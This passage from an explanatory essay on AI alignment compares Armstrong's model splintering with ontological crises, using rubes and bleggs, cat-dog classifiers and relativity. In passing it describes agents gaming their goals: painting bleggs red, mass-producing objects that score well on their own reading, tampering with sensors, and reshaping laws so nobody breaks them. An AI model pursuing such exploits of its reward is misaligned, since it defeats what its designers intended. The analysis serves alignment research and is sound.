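R*(e*) = w₁ × (red objects) + w₂ × (smooth objects) + w₃ × (cubes), with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

because a rube contributes the sum of the weights, which is 1, and a blegg contributes nothing. Now a red furred cube comes down the belt. It is red and a cube but not smooth, so it contributes w₁ + w₃, or 1 − w₂.

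| Goal | Ten rubes and seven bleggs | The same, plus one red furred cube |
|---|---|---|
| Count red objects | 10 | 11 |
| Count smooth objects | 10 | 10 |
| Count cubes | 10 | 11 |
| Weights of ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓ | 10 | 10⅔ |
| Weights of −1, 3 and −1 | 10 | 8 |

Since w₂ can be any number, so can the value of the new object. The old objects don't determine whether the agent should collect red furred cubes, ignore them or destroy them. The choice of weights used to have no effect on the agent's behaviour, but now it could determine most of what the agent does. An agent that counts red objects can reach a high score by painting bleggs red, while one that counts smooth objects would do better to shave them.

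Armstrong measures how tightly features go together by adding the entropies of the individual features and subtracting the entropy of their joint distribution. If rubes and bleggs are equally common in the old model, colour, texture and shape have one bit of entropy each. The joint distribution also has one bit, because any one feature determines the other two, so the measure is two bits. In a new model where all eight combinations are equally common, the joint distribution has three bits and the measure falls to zero.

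Franklin and colleagues mention a real case from medicine. An image classifier seemed good at detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, until researchers found that it was detecting chest drains. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the two appeared together in many of the images. The classifier was useless for patients with untreated collapsed lungs, who most needed it.

The factory in Yudkowsky's essay sorts its objects because bleggs usually contain vanadium and rubes palladium, and both metals are useful. About 2 per cent of ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium instead. These should go into the rube bin, but they glow in the dark like other bleggs, so anyone predicting their behaviour should treat them as bleggs. In Yudkowsky's view, "Is this a blegg?" stands in for some further question, such as which metal is inside, and a person who knows the further question can stop arguing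 about the word. This is sound advice for the factory's staff, but an agent told only to maximise rubes doesn't know what the rubes are for. It would have very little to go on in classifying an object pictured in Armstrong's slides, a furred egg that contains vanadium, like a blegg, but is red and doesn't glow in the dark, like a rube.

### Which readings are natural?

Having more than one refactoring is too weak a test for whether a refinement splinters a goal, because a single new environment outside the reach of q would then splinter every goal an agent could have. For example, the goal "count red objects, except for the furred cube that arrived this morning" is a refactoring because it agrees with the old goal on every rube and blegg, and anyone can write a similar exception for any other new object.

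Armstrong therefore considers only *natural* refactorings, which meet a further condition of naturalness or simplicity. For example, a goal that refers to an object's momentum has a natural refactoring in any new model where momentum still makes sense. Under the full definition, a refinement splinters a goal unless the goal has exactly one natural refactoring. A feature splinters if a goal of giving it some particular value would splinter.

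A goal can fail this test by having several natural refactorings, as with the rubes, or by having none. Armstrong said on AXRP that the air and fire of ancient Greek physics have no real continuation in modern physics, although some predictions made with them still hold, such as that a rock thrown into a pond will sink. The host, Daniel Filan, replied that people still talk about air and fire and mostly agree on which things around them are which. Armstrong asked whether the gas around another planet is air. Both seem right about different sets of environments, since the meaning of a goal about air is obvious in an Oxford living room but doubtful on Mars.

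The definition depends heavily on what counts as simple. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word *grue* for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, and *bleen* for the reverse. "Grue" seems contrived to us, but someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it, and would find "green" contrived. Whether a goal is simple therefore depends on which features are treated as basic. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, another article on the theory, the AI system creates and updates its own features, and people supply only one, the reward. Which refactorings were natural would then depend on the system's vocabulary, which nobody chose.

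The simplest interpretation of a goal may be wrong even when the vocabulary is familiar. Franklin and colleagues imagine training a classifier on pictures of wolves in snow and foxes on grass. Machine-learning systems tend to find the simplest difference that fits the data, and white is easier to tell from green than a wolf is from a fox. Anyone who identifies goals by their simplicity would have to explain why that method doesn't select "white".

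Armstrong found that new data can help a system work out which features to separate. In one of his simplest image tasks, each picture shows one handwritten digit above another, either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds of smaller ones, such as the upper left curve of the top zero, that would identify the class just as well. If the system then sees many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it can tell that the top and bottom digits are the features worth separating. If it sees pictures with half of a digit swapped, it should separate other features. The new pictures narrow down which readings matter in practice, but they don't show which one the designer intended, because they have no labels.

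### How closely must the readings agree?

New features can be harmless. Suppose a better camera shows that some of the red cubes are reddish-purple, with a redness of 0.9 on a scale from 0 for blue to 1 for red. They are still smooth cubes. If the agent counts each one as nine-tenths of a red object, a weighted goal gives it a score of 1 − 0.1w₁, which lies between 0.9 and 1 for any weight between 0 and 1. The readings of the goal differ, but too little to matter. Yudkowsky's worker faces a harder case, a purple egg halfway between red and blue, but the senior sorter still calls it a blegg without hesitation. It is furred, flexible and opaque like the rest, and 95 per cent of purple bleggs contain vanadium, compared with 98 per cent of ordinary ones.

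The definition therefore needs to allow readings that agree approximately. It also needs to tolerate small differences on the old environments. For example, Armstrong's 2020 account lists inertial mass as a feature that splintered with the theory of relativity. In Newton's mechanics, an object's mass is a fixed property, and it also equals the force on the object divided by its acceleration. In special relativity, that ratio can differ from the mass at rest. For an object moving at 80 per cent of the speed of light, the ratio is 1.67 times the mass at rest if the push comes from the side, and 4.63 times if the push is along the direction of motion. At the speed of a car, the mass at rest and the two ratios differ by roughly one part in a hundred trillion. Read strictly, the refactoring equation would rule out both ratios because of differences that no Newtonian physicist could have measured.

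On AXRP, Armstrong was more inclined to say that physics concepts have a single clear successor, and wondered whether this was partly because physicists had discarded the alternatives. Modern textbooks mostly use "mass" for the mass at rest. This convention works well, but an engineer whose goal was to make a fast particle hard to deflect would want one of the ratios instead.

How closely two readings of a goal need to agree depends on what the agent can do. They might agree on 99.9 per cent of the objects that come down the belt. But an agent that can manufacture objects will make whatever scores best on its own reading for the least effort. That may well be painted eggs, which could soon outnumber everything else. Small differences between readings can also add up to a large one over a series of changes.

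Goals that serve as safety limits can fail in the same way. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews proposals for AI systems that complete a task while changing little else in the world. One proposal lists billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises the agent for moving them from the values they would otherwise have had. The penalty could be the expected size of the largest deviation. The paper repeats Armstrong's objection to measures of this type, which is that an agent with a very good understanding of physics might work out that its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass moved.

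If we add the orbits to the list, and the agent disturbs them by about the same large amount whatever it does, the largest deviation is always in the orbits, so the penalty is the same for a harmless action and a massacre. The new feature is accurate, but adding it ruins a measure that worked before. Naiff and Goel want researchers to test each proposal against a formal model of refinement and refactoring, and report that the literature has little on the subject.

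### A new reading with every block

Filan illustrated the problem of strange readings to Armstrong with a common event, the growth of the blockchain that records Bitcoin transactions. Because the chain keeps getting longer, the world is in a new condition almost every day. Any concept could continue in the normal way after the next block is added, or it could reverse. For example, past evidence that someone wants a high bank balance also fits their wanting a high balance until the chain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Nobody can show the agent a fully worked-out example of a world with a longer chain, because making the extra blocks requires solving hard computational problems.

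Filan asked whether this means that models splinter all the time. Armstrong agreed, and said that the space of possible readings is huge and always growing, but the space of useful and acceptable ones is not. Filan then suspected an impossibility result, since a new feature might be irrelevant, like the length of the chain, or matter enormously, like a switch that turned off everyone's consciousness. Armstrong answered that people can tell the two cases apart very clearly.

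That judgement enters the formalism through the map q. If q ignores the length of the chain, it maps a world with one more block to the old environment with the same bank balance. The refactoring equation then determines the goal's value in that world, and the flipped reading isn't a refactoring. If q leaves the new world out, both readings satisfy the equation. Choosing q therefore already decides whether the blockchain matters. A carelessly chosen q could also map a world where nobody was conscious to the old environment where people behaved the same way, and the goal would then have to value the two equally.

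Armstrong first suggested combining the surplus readings conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms, so that an outcome must do reasonably well on all of them. Filan pointed out that the two readings about the bank balance can't be combined this way, since one is the other with its sign reversed. Armstrong conceded that the method doesn't really work for directly opposed values and called it a placeholder. He then argued that a real preference for a reversal should leave evidence, such as a stated plan to cash out on a certain date. Without such evidence, he would ignore readings of the grue and bleen type, as scientists do.

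Filan asked how to write this as code. Armstrong proposed averaging over many possible readings, on the grounds that the odd ones tend to cancel. People ignore the chance that waving an arm will cause a tsunami years later, because it might just as easily prevent one. Filan objected that a value X and its reversal −X average to zero, which would leave the agent indifferent to everything. According to Armstrong, the reversal is matched by an equally arbitrary reading that values the thing twice as much. With equal weights, −X and 2X average to X/2, so the agent would still want the right thing but would care about it half as much relative to its other goals. Cancelling the reversal exactly would take a reading that tripled the value, since −X and 3X average to X. The result depends on which odd readings are included and how they are weighted, so the method requires a prior over goals.

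Armstrong accepted this and compared the problem to induction in science, which also needs a prior to rule out grue. He suggested that the prior could come partly from the complexity of the odd readings, though he didn't want to rely on that too much. It could also come from the rest of human values, which don't reverse themselves for no reason, and from people's meta-preferences, since most people would say they don't want their values to flip when a blockchain grows. This is close to Colthurst's position on translating goals between ontologies.

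The comparison with induction seems fair, so the blockchain is no more of an obstacle to having goals than grue is to a science of emeralds. But a scientist who wrongly expects emeralds to turn blue will eventually see one that is still green. An agent that starts emptying a bank account when the next block arrives will see nothing that counts against its reading of the goal, unless the account's owner complains and the agent treats the complaint as evidence.

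### Generalised models

Armstrong later rebuilt the account using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the transformations between them. The objects here are world models, under the name *generalised models*, and the transformations are called *morphisms*. A morphism is a relation r that links environments of one model to environments of another. It is more flexible than q, because one old environment may have many new counterparts and one new environment may have many old ones. In the strict version, r must satisfy two conditions:

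Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B))

A is any set of old environments, and r(A) is the set of new environments linked to at least one member of A. Likewise, B is any set of new environments, and r⁻¹(B) is the set of old environments linked to at least one member of B. Armstrong pictures probability as flowing along the links, and the conditions ensure that none is lost or created.

Suppose the old model gives rubes and bleggs a probability of 0.5 each, and the new model divides rubes into pale ones (0.2) and dark ones (0.3). If r links the old rubes to both shades and bleggs to bleggs, both conditions hold. If the new model instead raises dark rubes to 0.4 and lowers bleggs to 0.4, the two shades together have a probability of 0.6. This exceeds the old rubes' 0.5, so r is no longer a morphism.

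*Generalised models* describes two models that meet the conditions as consistent facets of one underlying reality. This doesn't fit the move from Newton to Einstein, where the old theory was a little wrong, so the article also allows imperfect morphisms. It measures the imperfection of r by a length, L(r), the smallest total change to the two models' probabilities that would make the conditions hold. In the second version of the rube example, L(r) is 0.2, because changing the old probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 is enough.

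The length is a useful measure of how far two models disagree about probabilities, but not of splintering. Suppose the new model gives red furred cubes a probability of 0.01, links them to nothing in the old model, and divides the remaining probability equally between rubes and bleggs. L(r) is then only 0.02, a tenth of the length in the example with the shades. Yet the shades left the goal of counting rubes intact, while the furred cubes give it several conflicting readings. Neither the two conditions nor the length refers to a goal, so they can't reflect how much an improbable object matters to one.

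*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* makes the more basic objection that the theory hasn't settled which transformations should count as morphisms, a gap the critic found while trying to prove theorems about splintering. A relation either links two environments or doesn't, whereas the models use probabilities. The critic doesn't think any of the conditions Armstrong considers captures the changes that matter, and even an ordinary update on new evidence fits them badly. The critic suggests replacing the relation with a joint probability distribution over the features of both models, from which one could recover each model's own distribution. With the right morphisms, mathematicians might be able to prove that a procedure for updating models is safe, or that it must fail under certain conditions.

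Armstrong is also doubtful. According to the slides, the theory handles changes of environment well, but features and improvements to Q fit poorly into the category theory, which makes the transitions between models hard to understand. He told AXRP that the formalism may be too general, and that it is easy to construct toy examples in it where extending a concept succeeds and others where it fails. He built it so that any change of ontology, however strange, could be written down in one framework. He said experiments will have to determine whether it is useful as more than an aid to thought.

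## Is an ontological crisis a large case of splintering?

Armstrong connected ontological crises with unfamiliar environments several years before he wrote about model splintering. In the title of a short note from January 2016, listed in the LessWrong index *Ontological Crisis*, he asked whether a crisis is the same thing as out-of-environment behaviour, in which an AI system acts well in the setting where its designers trained it and badly in a more varied one. In both cases, he argued, the system has learned to respond to certain regularities and can no longer rely on them, either because it discovers that they weren't what it thought or because they don't hold in the new environment. Both errors could be seen as poor extrapolation from limited training data.

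On AXRP, Armstrong defended a similar idea with his continuum, which runs from a repainted car to a new ontology. Filan had asked whether concept extrapolation was only for learning how the world works, or also for going somewhere unfamiliar where the laws of physics are the same. Armstrong replied that one framework covers both. The car is at the easy end because a map that ignores colour is enough to handle the change. Energy is further along because relativity changed physicists' concept of it, though the new concept is clearly continuous with the old one.

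The way some agents learn also supports the idea of a continuum. Armstrong pointed out in 2020 that AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that predict its observations, would process a revolution in physics like any other update. It would lower the probability of programs that mimic classical physics and raise the probability of programs that mimic quantum physics, just as it adjusts probabilities after every observation. Armstrong meant this as a criticism of such agents, but it also suggests that there may be no sharp line between learning a fact and changing an ontology.

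A reply to one of his older posts on ontological crises argues that an AI system will have to generalise its values long before it reaches a crisis, and that if it has done so well until then, it will very probably continue to do so. This assumes that a crisis requires the same skill as the earlier cases, which is the point in dispute.

The continuum shows that changes of model range from trivial to bewildering, but not that they are all difficult for the same reason. Armstrong's own attempt to measure the severity of a crisis suggests that they aren't. He lists four elements of a crisis: a completely different way of seeing the world, similar predictions in standard situations, very different predictions in unusual situations, and different probabilities for those unusual situations. The length L(r), which measures how far two models' probabilities are from matching, combines the last three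 but omits the first, for which Armstrong tentatively suggests a separate measure. The length is therefore zero for two models that make identical predictions in unrelated vocabularies, even though an agent that moved from one to the other would lose every term in its goal.

### Black cats and white dogs

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning* (2021) sets out a way to design safety mechanisms for very capable AI systems. A comment on Armstrong's 2020 account, apparently also by Holtman, objects that splintering is only weakly connected to unfamiliar environments.

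The comment's example is a classifier that tells cats from dogs in colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. Its features are the labels "cat" and "dog" and a symbol for each of the 2^240,000 possible pictures. Its probability distribution gives the chance that a particular picture shows a cat. The designer trains it on correctly labelled pictures, but all the cats in them are black and all the dogs are white, so the classifier learns to tell them apart by colour. Then someone shows it white cats, black dogs and cats that look a bit like pandas.

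The classifier now makes mistakes, but its features and probabilities haven't changed. It hasn't refined its model, so a refinement can't have caused the mistakes. Holtman concludes that moving out of distribution, meaning away from the kind of data used in training, happens to a system, while splintering is something a system does to itself. Holtman also offers a less strict version, in which either a move out of distribution or certain updates to the model can cause splintering. In that version, some of Armstrong's proposed measures would detect both causes, and others only the updates.

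Armstrong's definitions do cover the classifier. His companion article, *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020), includes a category called *environment extension*, in which the features stay the same and the set of environments grows. The two descriptions differ because they are about different models. Holtman describes the classifier's own model, which covers every possible picture from the start. Armstrong's definition fits the situations the designer had in mind when supplying the labels, which included only black cats and white dogs. In this sense, a goal can splinter while the agent's own model stays the same. An ontological crisis can't happen that way, because a utility function defined on all the agent's states is still defined on them if the states haven't changed.

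Armstrong replied by asking why the distinction was important, since insights about one situation might apply to the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. A designer could make a move out of distribution less likely or less harmful by improving the agent's environment or helping the agent detect that the environment has changed. The designer would prevent dangerous updates by adding something to the learning system itself. Holtman agreed that once the agent is in trouble, the remedies might be much the same, such as switching it off. Armstrong said he was most interested in what an agent could do for itself when it suspected it was out of distribution, ideally without anyone turning it off.

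Holtman seems right about prevention. The comment recommends defining a reward only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, and keeping those features in every later model. This protects the goal from updates to the model, but it doesn't help with the carbon dioxide sensors described by Franklin and colleagues, whose readings remain in the model after the system has learned to tamper with them. Conversely, a designer could make sure that the classifier saw only black cats and white dogs, but this wouldn't help an agent that stopped representing cats.

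It isn't always possible to tell whether a system underwent a change or caused it. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI system whose job includes enforcing the law. During training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the system. A more powerful system could influence what the law says, and might then find it easiest to have laws that nobody breaks. In this case, the features stop correlating because the agent's actions changed the world, not its model. Armstrong suggests that designers may want an AI system to be extra cautious in such cases.

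In another example from the article, people click a button to say whether they were happy with a conversation, and the system's reward is 1 if they were and 0 if not. The system later adds a feature for smiling and finds that smiles in its old data match the reward almost perfectly. It now has two candidates for what the reward is about, but the goal has not splintered, because pursuing either one achieves the other. The goal splinters when the system meets people who smile and leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random. This required both an update that let the system represent the difference and a change of circumstances that made the difference matter. The cat classifier needed only the change of circumstances, because its pixels already distinguished a white cat from a white dog.

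According to a reply to Armstrong's 2016 note, the problems differ in the evidence an agent would need. On this view, an agent that keeps its labelled examples can use them to redefine its old concepts in a new ontology, but a move to an unfamiliar environment may require more data, however good the agent is. For example, an agent with records of rooms that were warm enough could describe those rooms in terms of molecules and work out what they had in common. By contrast, going over the black cats and white dogs again would not reveal what the designer thinks of white cats. This test is useful, although an agent redefining a concept may also find that several definitions fit its old examples.

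Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that even ontology identification is an umbrella term for many problems that differ in difficulty. Pärnpuu separates changes of granularity, where a model describes the same environment in more or less detail, from changes of context, where the level of detail stays the same but the setting differs. Replacing atoms with subatomic particles changes the granularity. Moving from a culture where a pointing gesture is neutral to one where it is a serious insult changes the context. The classifier seems to face a change of context, and the diamond maximizer a change of granularity. But these categories describe only how the model has changed, and finer detail can leave a goal with one clear meaning or give it several.

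### Two maps from new to old

De Blanc's and Armstrong's formalisms show more exactly what is missing in each case. The comparison that follows is independent of both authors. Each formalism evaluates an old goal by mapping new states to old ones, but the two maps do different jobs:

| | De Blanc's map, φ | Armstrong's map, q |
|---|---|---|
| **Where it comes from** | A search that compares the two models | Part of the definition of a refinement |
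| **Which new states it covers** | All of them | All or only some |
| **What it assigns to a new state** | Probabilities over old states | A single old environment |
| **What remains to be settled** | Nothing, once the search has chosen a map | The goal's value wherever q doesn't apply |

De Blanc therefore starts one step earlier than Armstrong. An agent that has just replaced atoms with quantum fields doesn't have a q and has to find one. Armstrong's definition takes q as given, and the difficulty begins where q no longer applies.

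*Technical model refinement formalism* directly links splintering to ontological crises. It says that features splinter when no single natural map from all the new environments to the old ones extends q. De Blanc's φ is a map of this kind, except that it may divide a new state between several old ones. It gives the goal a value in every new state, so an agent that relied on it could have a splintered goal without knowing. In the corridor, φ divided the middle square almost equally between two old squares. This could have warned the designer that the square's meaning was in doubt, but the agent would have just averaged the two utilities.

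Extending a map is also more restrictive than extending a goal. Suppose each environment contains one object, and a rube is worth 1 and a blegg 0. If φ maps a red furred cube to these two old environments, the cube's value is an average of 1 and 0, so it can't be below 0 or above 1. But an extended goal with weights of −1, 3 and −1 for red, smooth and cubic agrees with the old goal on rubes and bleggs and gives the furred cube a value of −2. That goal is contrived, but the restriction could matter if the new model includes a disaster worse than anything the old one could describe, because U∘φ can't give the disaster a lower value than the worst old state.

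De Blanc's search has trouble with the cats and dogs example. Suppose the old model has two states, "black cat" and "white dog", and the camera reports colour and shape without error. The new model adds a "white cat" state, which produces a reading that neither old state can produce. Every possible φ therefore has an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the search cannot choose between them.

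Allowing for camera errors makes the scores finite, but the result then depends on the error rates. Suppose the camera gets the colour wrong once in every 100 pictures and the shape once in every 1,000. A black cat will look like a white cat with probability of about 0.01, and a white dog will do so with probability of about 0.001. If nothing else distinguishes the states, the best φ matches white cats almost entirely with black cats. If we swap the two error rates, it matches them with white dogs. But the error rates are not evidence of whether the designer wanted the system to find cats or black animals.

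Both formalisms also have difficulty when one old state becomes many. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at 20 °C and one bar, and its old model doesn't distinguish between gases. The new model does, but q discards the extra detail, so the refactoring equation gives a room full of carbon monoxide the same value as a room full of air. A φ that matched both rooms with the same old state would do this too. The goal has a definite value in each room, but the people in the room would want the agent to tell the gases apart. In Colthurst's staircase, a milder example, ten new positions inherit the utility of one old position.

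Armstrong uses separate terms for these changes in his later theory. A *refinement*, now in a narrower sense, relates one old world to several new ones, while an *inclusion* adds worlds that correspond to nothing in the old model. One summary of the 2020 account describes splintering as a one-to-many relation between coarse and fine environments, which sounds like refinement in this narrower sense. But a goal can have several conflicting refactorings only if q doesn't cover some of the new environments.

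De Blanc suggests a way to merge the two problems. A designer could specify a single large model, give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. The agent would then have no new ontology to adopt and would be extending a partly defined goal, as in Armstrong's account. De Blanc mentions this only as a possible direction for later work and doesn't say how the agent should generalise.

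### Four cases

If an ontological crisis is just a large case of splintering, a change of ontology should always separate features that used to occur together, at least slightly. If they are different problems, each should be able to occur without the other.

| Change | Does the ontology change? | Do the features come apart? | What does the goal need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat turns out to be molecular motion | Yes | No | A map to the old states |
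| The classifier meets white cats | No | Yes | A decision about the new cases |
| Mass after relativity | Yes | Yes | A map and a decision |
| A better law of refraction | No | No | Nothing |

An agent can have an ontological crisis without its goal splintering. Around 1800, many scientists believed that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot things to cold ones. Physicists later explained heat as the motion of molecules. If an agent with the goal of keeping a room at 20 °C switched from the old theory to the new one, it would need a map from arrangements of molecules to temperatures. For a simple gas, it could use the average energy of the molecules' movement through space, which is proportional to the absolute temperature and is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule at 20 °C. An enormous number of arrangements correspond to each temperature, but the differences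 between them don't matter for this goal. The signs of a warm room, such as a high thermometer reading and melting butter, are also the same under both theories.

Temperature did splinter, but the new theory of heat didn't cause the split. Armstrong told AXRP that the old idea of a hot or cold day became two concepts, one in physics (the rate at which energy changes with entropy) and one in the study of how people feel heat. These certainly differ, since people can sit for several minutes in a sauna whose air is at 90 °C, but water at that temperature would scald them. But anyone with a thermometer could have discovered this while still believing in caloric.

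A goal of storing as much caloric as possible in a tank of gas would have fared worse. Some of what physicists believed about caloric is true of energy and some is true of entropy, so the agent could read its goal either way. Opening a valve to let the gas expand into an empty tank next door would raise its entropy but leave its energy the same, so whether this serves the goal depends on the reading. The same change of ontology leaves one goal intact and splinters another, so the size of the change can't by itself determine whether a goal splinters.

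The classifier of cats and dogs is the opposite case. Every new picture is made of the same kind of pixels as the old ones, and the classifier returns an answer for each. Someone still has to decide whether "cat" meant the shape or the colour. A map between ontologies wouldn't help, because the old and new pictures are already described in the same terms.

In Newton's physics, a state of the world is an arrangement of particles at one moment. Each particle has a fixed mass, and the mass of a collection is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, observers moving relative to one another disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. To map a relativistic world back to Newtonian states, the agent must first choose which observer's judgment of simultaneity to use.

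Even after the agent has made that choice, features that matched in its old world model can differ in the new one. A helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less rest mass than the two protons and two neutrons that combine to form it. An agent that wants as much mass as possible in its stock of particles should prevent them from combining if it counts the rest mass of each whole nucleus, but it has no reason to do so if it adds up the rest masses of the individual protons and neutrons. The 2020 account gives "total rest mass" as an example of a feature that splinters under special relativity.

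Armstrong gives a more worrying example of a goal that relativity makes ambiguous. An agent that wants to maximise pleasure over time might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move. Suppose a person has 60 happy years left and travels at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Those years take 100 years by clocks on Earth, so an agent that multiplies happiness by Earth time has a reason to send people travelling. Suppose another agent counts years by the travellers' own clocks but stops counting 50 Earth years from now. A traveller will have lived only 30 years by then, so this agent would keep everyone at home. At the speed of a train, the clocks differ far too little to affect either agent's choice.

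The formal comparison is weakest in cases like these, where the old theory was slightly wrong as well as less detailed. According to *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a relation between two models is easy to interpret when the models are compatible descriptions of the same world, but loses its clear meaning when they fundamentally disagree. If so, mapping a relativistic world to a Newtonian one requires choosing what counts as a match, as well as working out which states match.

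*Technical model refinement formalism* uses a change in the law of refraction as an example of a refinement that improves only the probabilities. Suppose an agent aims a beam of light at a coin on the bottom of a water tank one metre deep. Under its old law, the beam's angle in the water is proportional to its angle of arrival, both measured from the vertical. For a beam arriving at 60 degrees, the old law gives an angle of about 45 degrees in the water, while the correct law, which uses the sines of the angles, gives about 41. The agent misses the coin by about 15 centimetres with the old law but hits it with the new one, and nobody has to reinterpret its goal.

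A change in probabilities alone can still make different readings of a goal conflict. In the 2020 account, a model can include blue cubes but give them a probability of zero. The readings of "maximise rubes" then agree in every environment the agent thinks possible. If the agent later learns that blue cubes exist, it can raise their probability without adding any feature or environment, and the readings will conflict. This update belongs in the same category as the classifier.

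A better estimate can also show that a goal was pointless from the start. Pärnpuu calls this a *warrantless goal* and gives the example of a system that must find the sister of someone who has none. The goal may have one clear meaning, but the system can never achieve it.

### Degree or kind?

The heat and classifier cases suggest that an ontological crisis differs from splintering in kind, not just in size. However strange the classifier's new pictures were, it wouldn't need a map between ontologies as long as they were made of the same pixels. We could replace the theory of heat several more times without giving the goal of a 20 °C room a second meaning, provided each new theory recovered ordinary temperatures.

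Holtman's comment includes a point that can be used against this conclusion, although Holtman doesn't use it that way. Mathematical modelling is so flexible that we can describe any system as having a fixed set of features if we put all its later changes into the probabilities. A model that contained both caloric and molecules from the beginning would never change its ontology, but would just move probability from one to the other, as AIXI does. Whether the heat example involves a new ontology therefore depends partly on how we describe the agent.

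This is a fair point about the labels, but the tasks still differ. In the combined model, the goal would give values to states described in terms of caloric and none to states described in terms of molecules. The agent would still need to discover that a certain average energy corresponds to a certain temperature before it could use its goal. With the cats and dogs, the old and new pictures are both described by pixels, so the designer can immediately write two candidate rules, one for shape and one for colour, and compare them. With heat, the old and new states share no terms in which to write a candidate rule, so the agent has to rely on something else, such as the sensor readings and actions that de Blanc's method uses.

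Armstrong's continuum is more convincing as a description of how much of each difficulty a change involves. Revolutions in physics tend to involve both, and once an agent has found a map for familiar situations, the remaining difficulty is splintering. The two also have a common source, since the available evidence may not determine a map, as with the coin in the sealed box, just as it may not determine a reading. In that broad sense, Armstrong's 2016 suggestion that both are poor extrapolation from limited data seems correct. But a designer still has to know whether the map or the reading is missing, and with relativity the map has to come first. Until the agent can relate Newtonian masses to relativistic quantities, nobody can ask it which of those quantities it should maximise.

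## Are many small changes safer than one large one?

An AI system that keeps learning will usually change its world model many times before it faces a change as drastic as a new physics. After each change, its designers can check whether its goal still works. If the goal still works after many small changes, one might expect it to work after a large one too.

A commenter made this argument in reply to *AI ontology crises*, a short typology Armstrong posted in October 2011 while considering what would happen if a method like de Blanc's failed. The typology assumes that an AI system's goal and all its hypotheses are written in a single ontology, and the commenter doubted that anyone would build a system that way. The commenter argued that a more realistic system would have practised extending its values long before any crisis, and that if it had done this well so far, it was overwhelmingly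 likely to keep doing so.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made a related argument from animal breeding. He thinks that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably keep both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He also thinks that if the smartest of the friendly humans ran the process carefully at every stage, it might not break down until the humans being bred were far more capable than people are now.

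Ordinary experience gives these arguments some support. Physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a first course in quantum mechanics, although few changes of ontology are larger. But people who lose their belief in God often do change their goals. An agent whose intelligence keeps growing may go through so many changes of ontology that some of them are bound to change its goals.

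The argument assumes that each change is the same kind of test. If so, and if nobody knew beforehand how hard the test was, Laplace's rule of succession applies. A goal that has survived all of *n* changes then has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of surviving the next, which is about 95 per cent after twenty changes. The rule doesn't apply if the twenty-first change is a different kind of test. For example, an agent that has always kept its old vocabulary may have had plenty of practice at choosing between readings of its goal, but none at finding a map from one ontology to another.

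A change that barely alters an agent's world model can also have large consequences. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the challenge of ensuring that an AI system's motivations generalise safely on the first safety-critical try, even if the system isn't pretending to share its designers' aims. A system that gains access to a power station may learn little new about the world, but its earlier successes all came from situations where a mistake would have done less harm.

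The argument also depends on someone knowing that the earlier changes went well, which a result in Armstrong's 2020 account of splintering makes harder than it seems.

### Two smooth steps and one rough one

Plain refactorings form chains. If R\* agrees with R wherever the map q applies, and R\*\* agrees with R\* wherever a second map q\* applies, then

R\*\*(e) = R\*(q\*(e)) = R(q(q\*(e)))

wherever both maps apply, so R\*\* is also a refactoring of R. Armstrong points out that natural refactorings, the simple ones used to define splintering, need not chain in this way. A goal can pass through two changes with one natural reading each time, even though a direct comparison of the first model with the last would have revealed a choice.

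Armstrong's example has a training environment in which every red object is a cube and every blue object an egg, and a general environment in which colour and shape vary independently. He gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose an agent trains on 50 red cubes and 50 blue eggs, and its model represents only colour. Its reward is 50, which it takes to be the number of red objects. It then meets a new collection:

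| | Cubes | Eggs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| **Blue** | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

If the agent still sees only colour, the obvious way to continue is to count red objects, which gives 55. When it later gets a camera that shows shape, its goal already refers to red objects and its new model still includes the colour red, so the obvious answer is again 55. Neither change gives the agent a reason for doubt.

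Now suppose the agent goes directly from the training model to the model with both features. Everything rewarded in training was a red cube, so the agent can read its goal as counting red objects, which gives 55, or as counting cubes, which gives 45. Both readings gave 50 in training but now they differ, so the goal has splintered.

The order of the small changes also matters. If the agent gets the better camera while it is still in training, it finds 50 red objects and 50 cubes, and choosing between them makes no difference. When it then meets the new collection, the two readings conflict, and the agent can notice this if it has kept both.

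| Route | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|
| New objects, then shape | 55 | 55 |
| Shape, then new objects | 50 on either reading | 55 or 45 |
| Both at once | 55 or 45 | – |

The problem on the first route starts with the 15 red eggs. While the agent could see only colour, it had to give them some value, and it had only one natural way to do so based on colour. By the time it can see that they are eggs, it has already been counting them towards the goal. That history looks like evidence that eggs can satisfy the goal, although no person ever said they could.

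The agent's total of 55 is correct if the designer cared about colour, but if the designer cared about shape, the agent is counting 15 objects it should ignore and ignoring 5 it should count. An agent on any of the three routes has the same evidence about what the designer wanted, but the one that took the first route appears to have a perfect record of generalising its goal. This seriously weakens the argument from past success, because a designer could mistake an undetected ambiguity for a success and use it as evidence for the next prediction.

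An agent should also compare its readings object by object, because totals can hide disagreements. The two totals differ by only 10, although the readings disagree about 20 objects. If there had been 10 red eggs and 10 blue cubes, both totals would have been 50, and comparing them would not have revealed the disagreement.

### Going back to the training model

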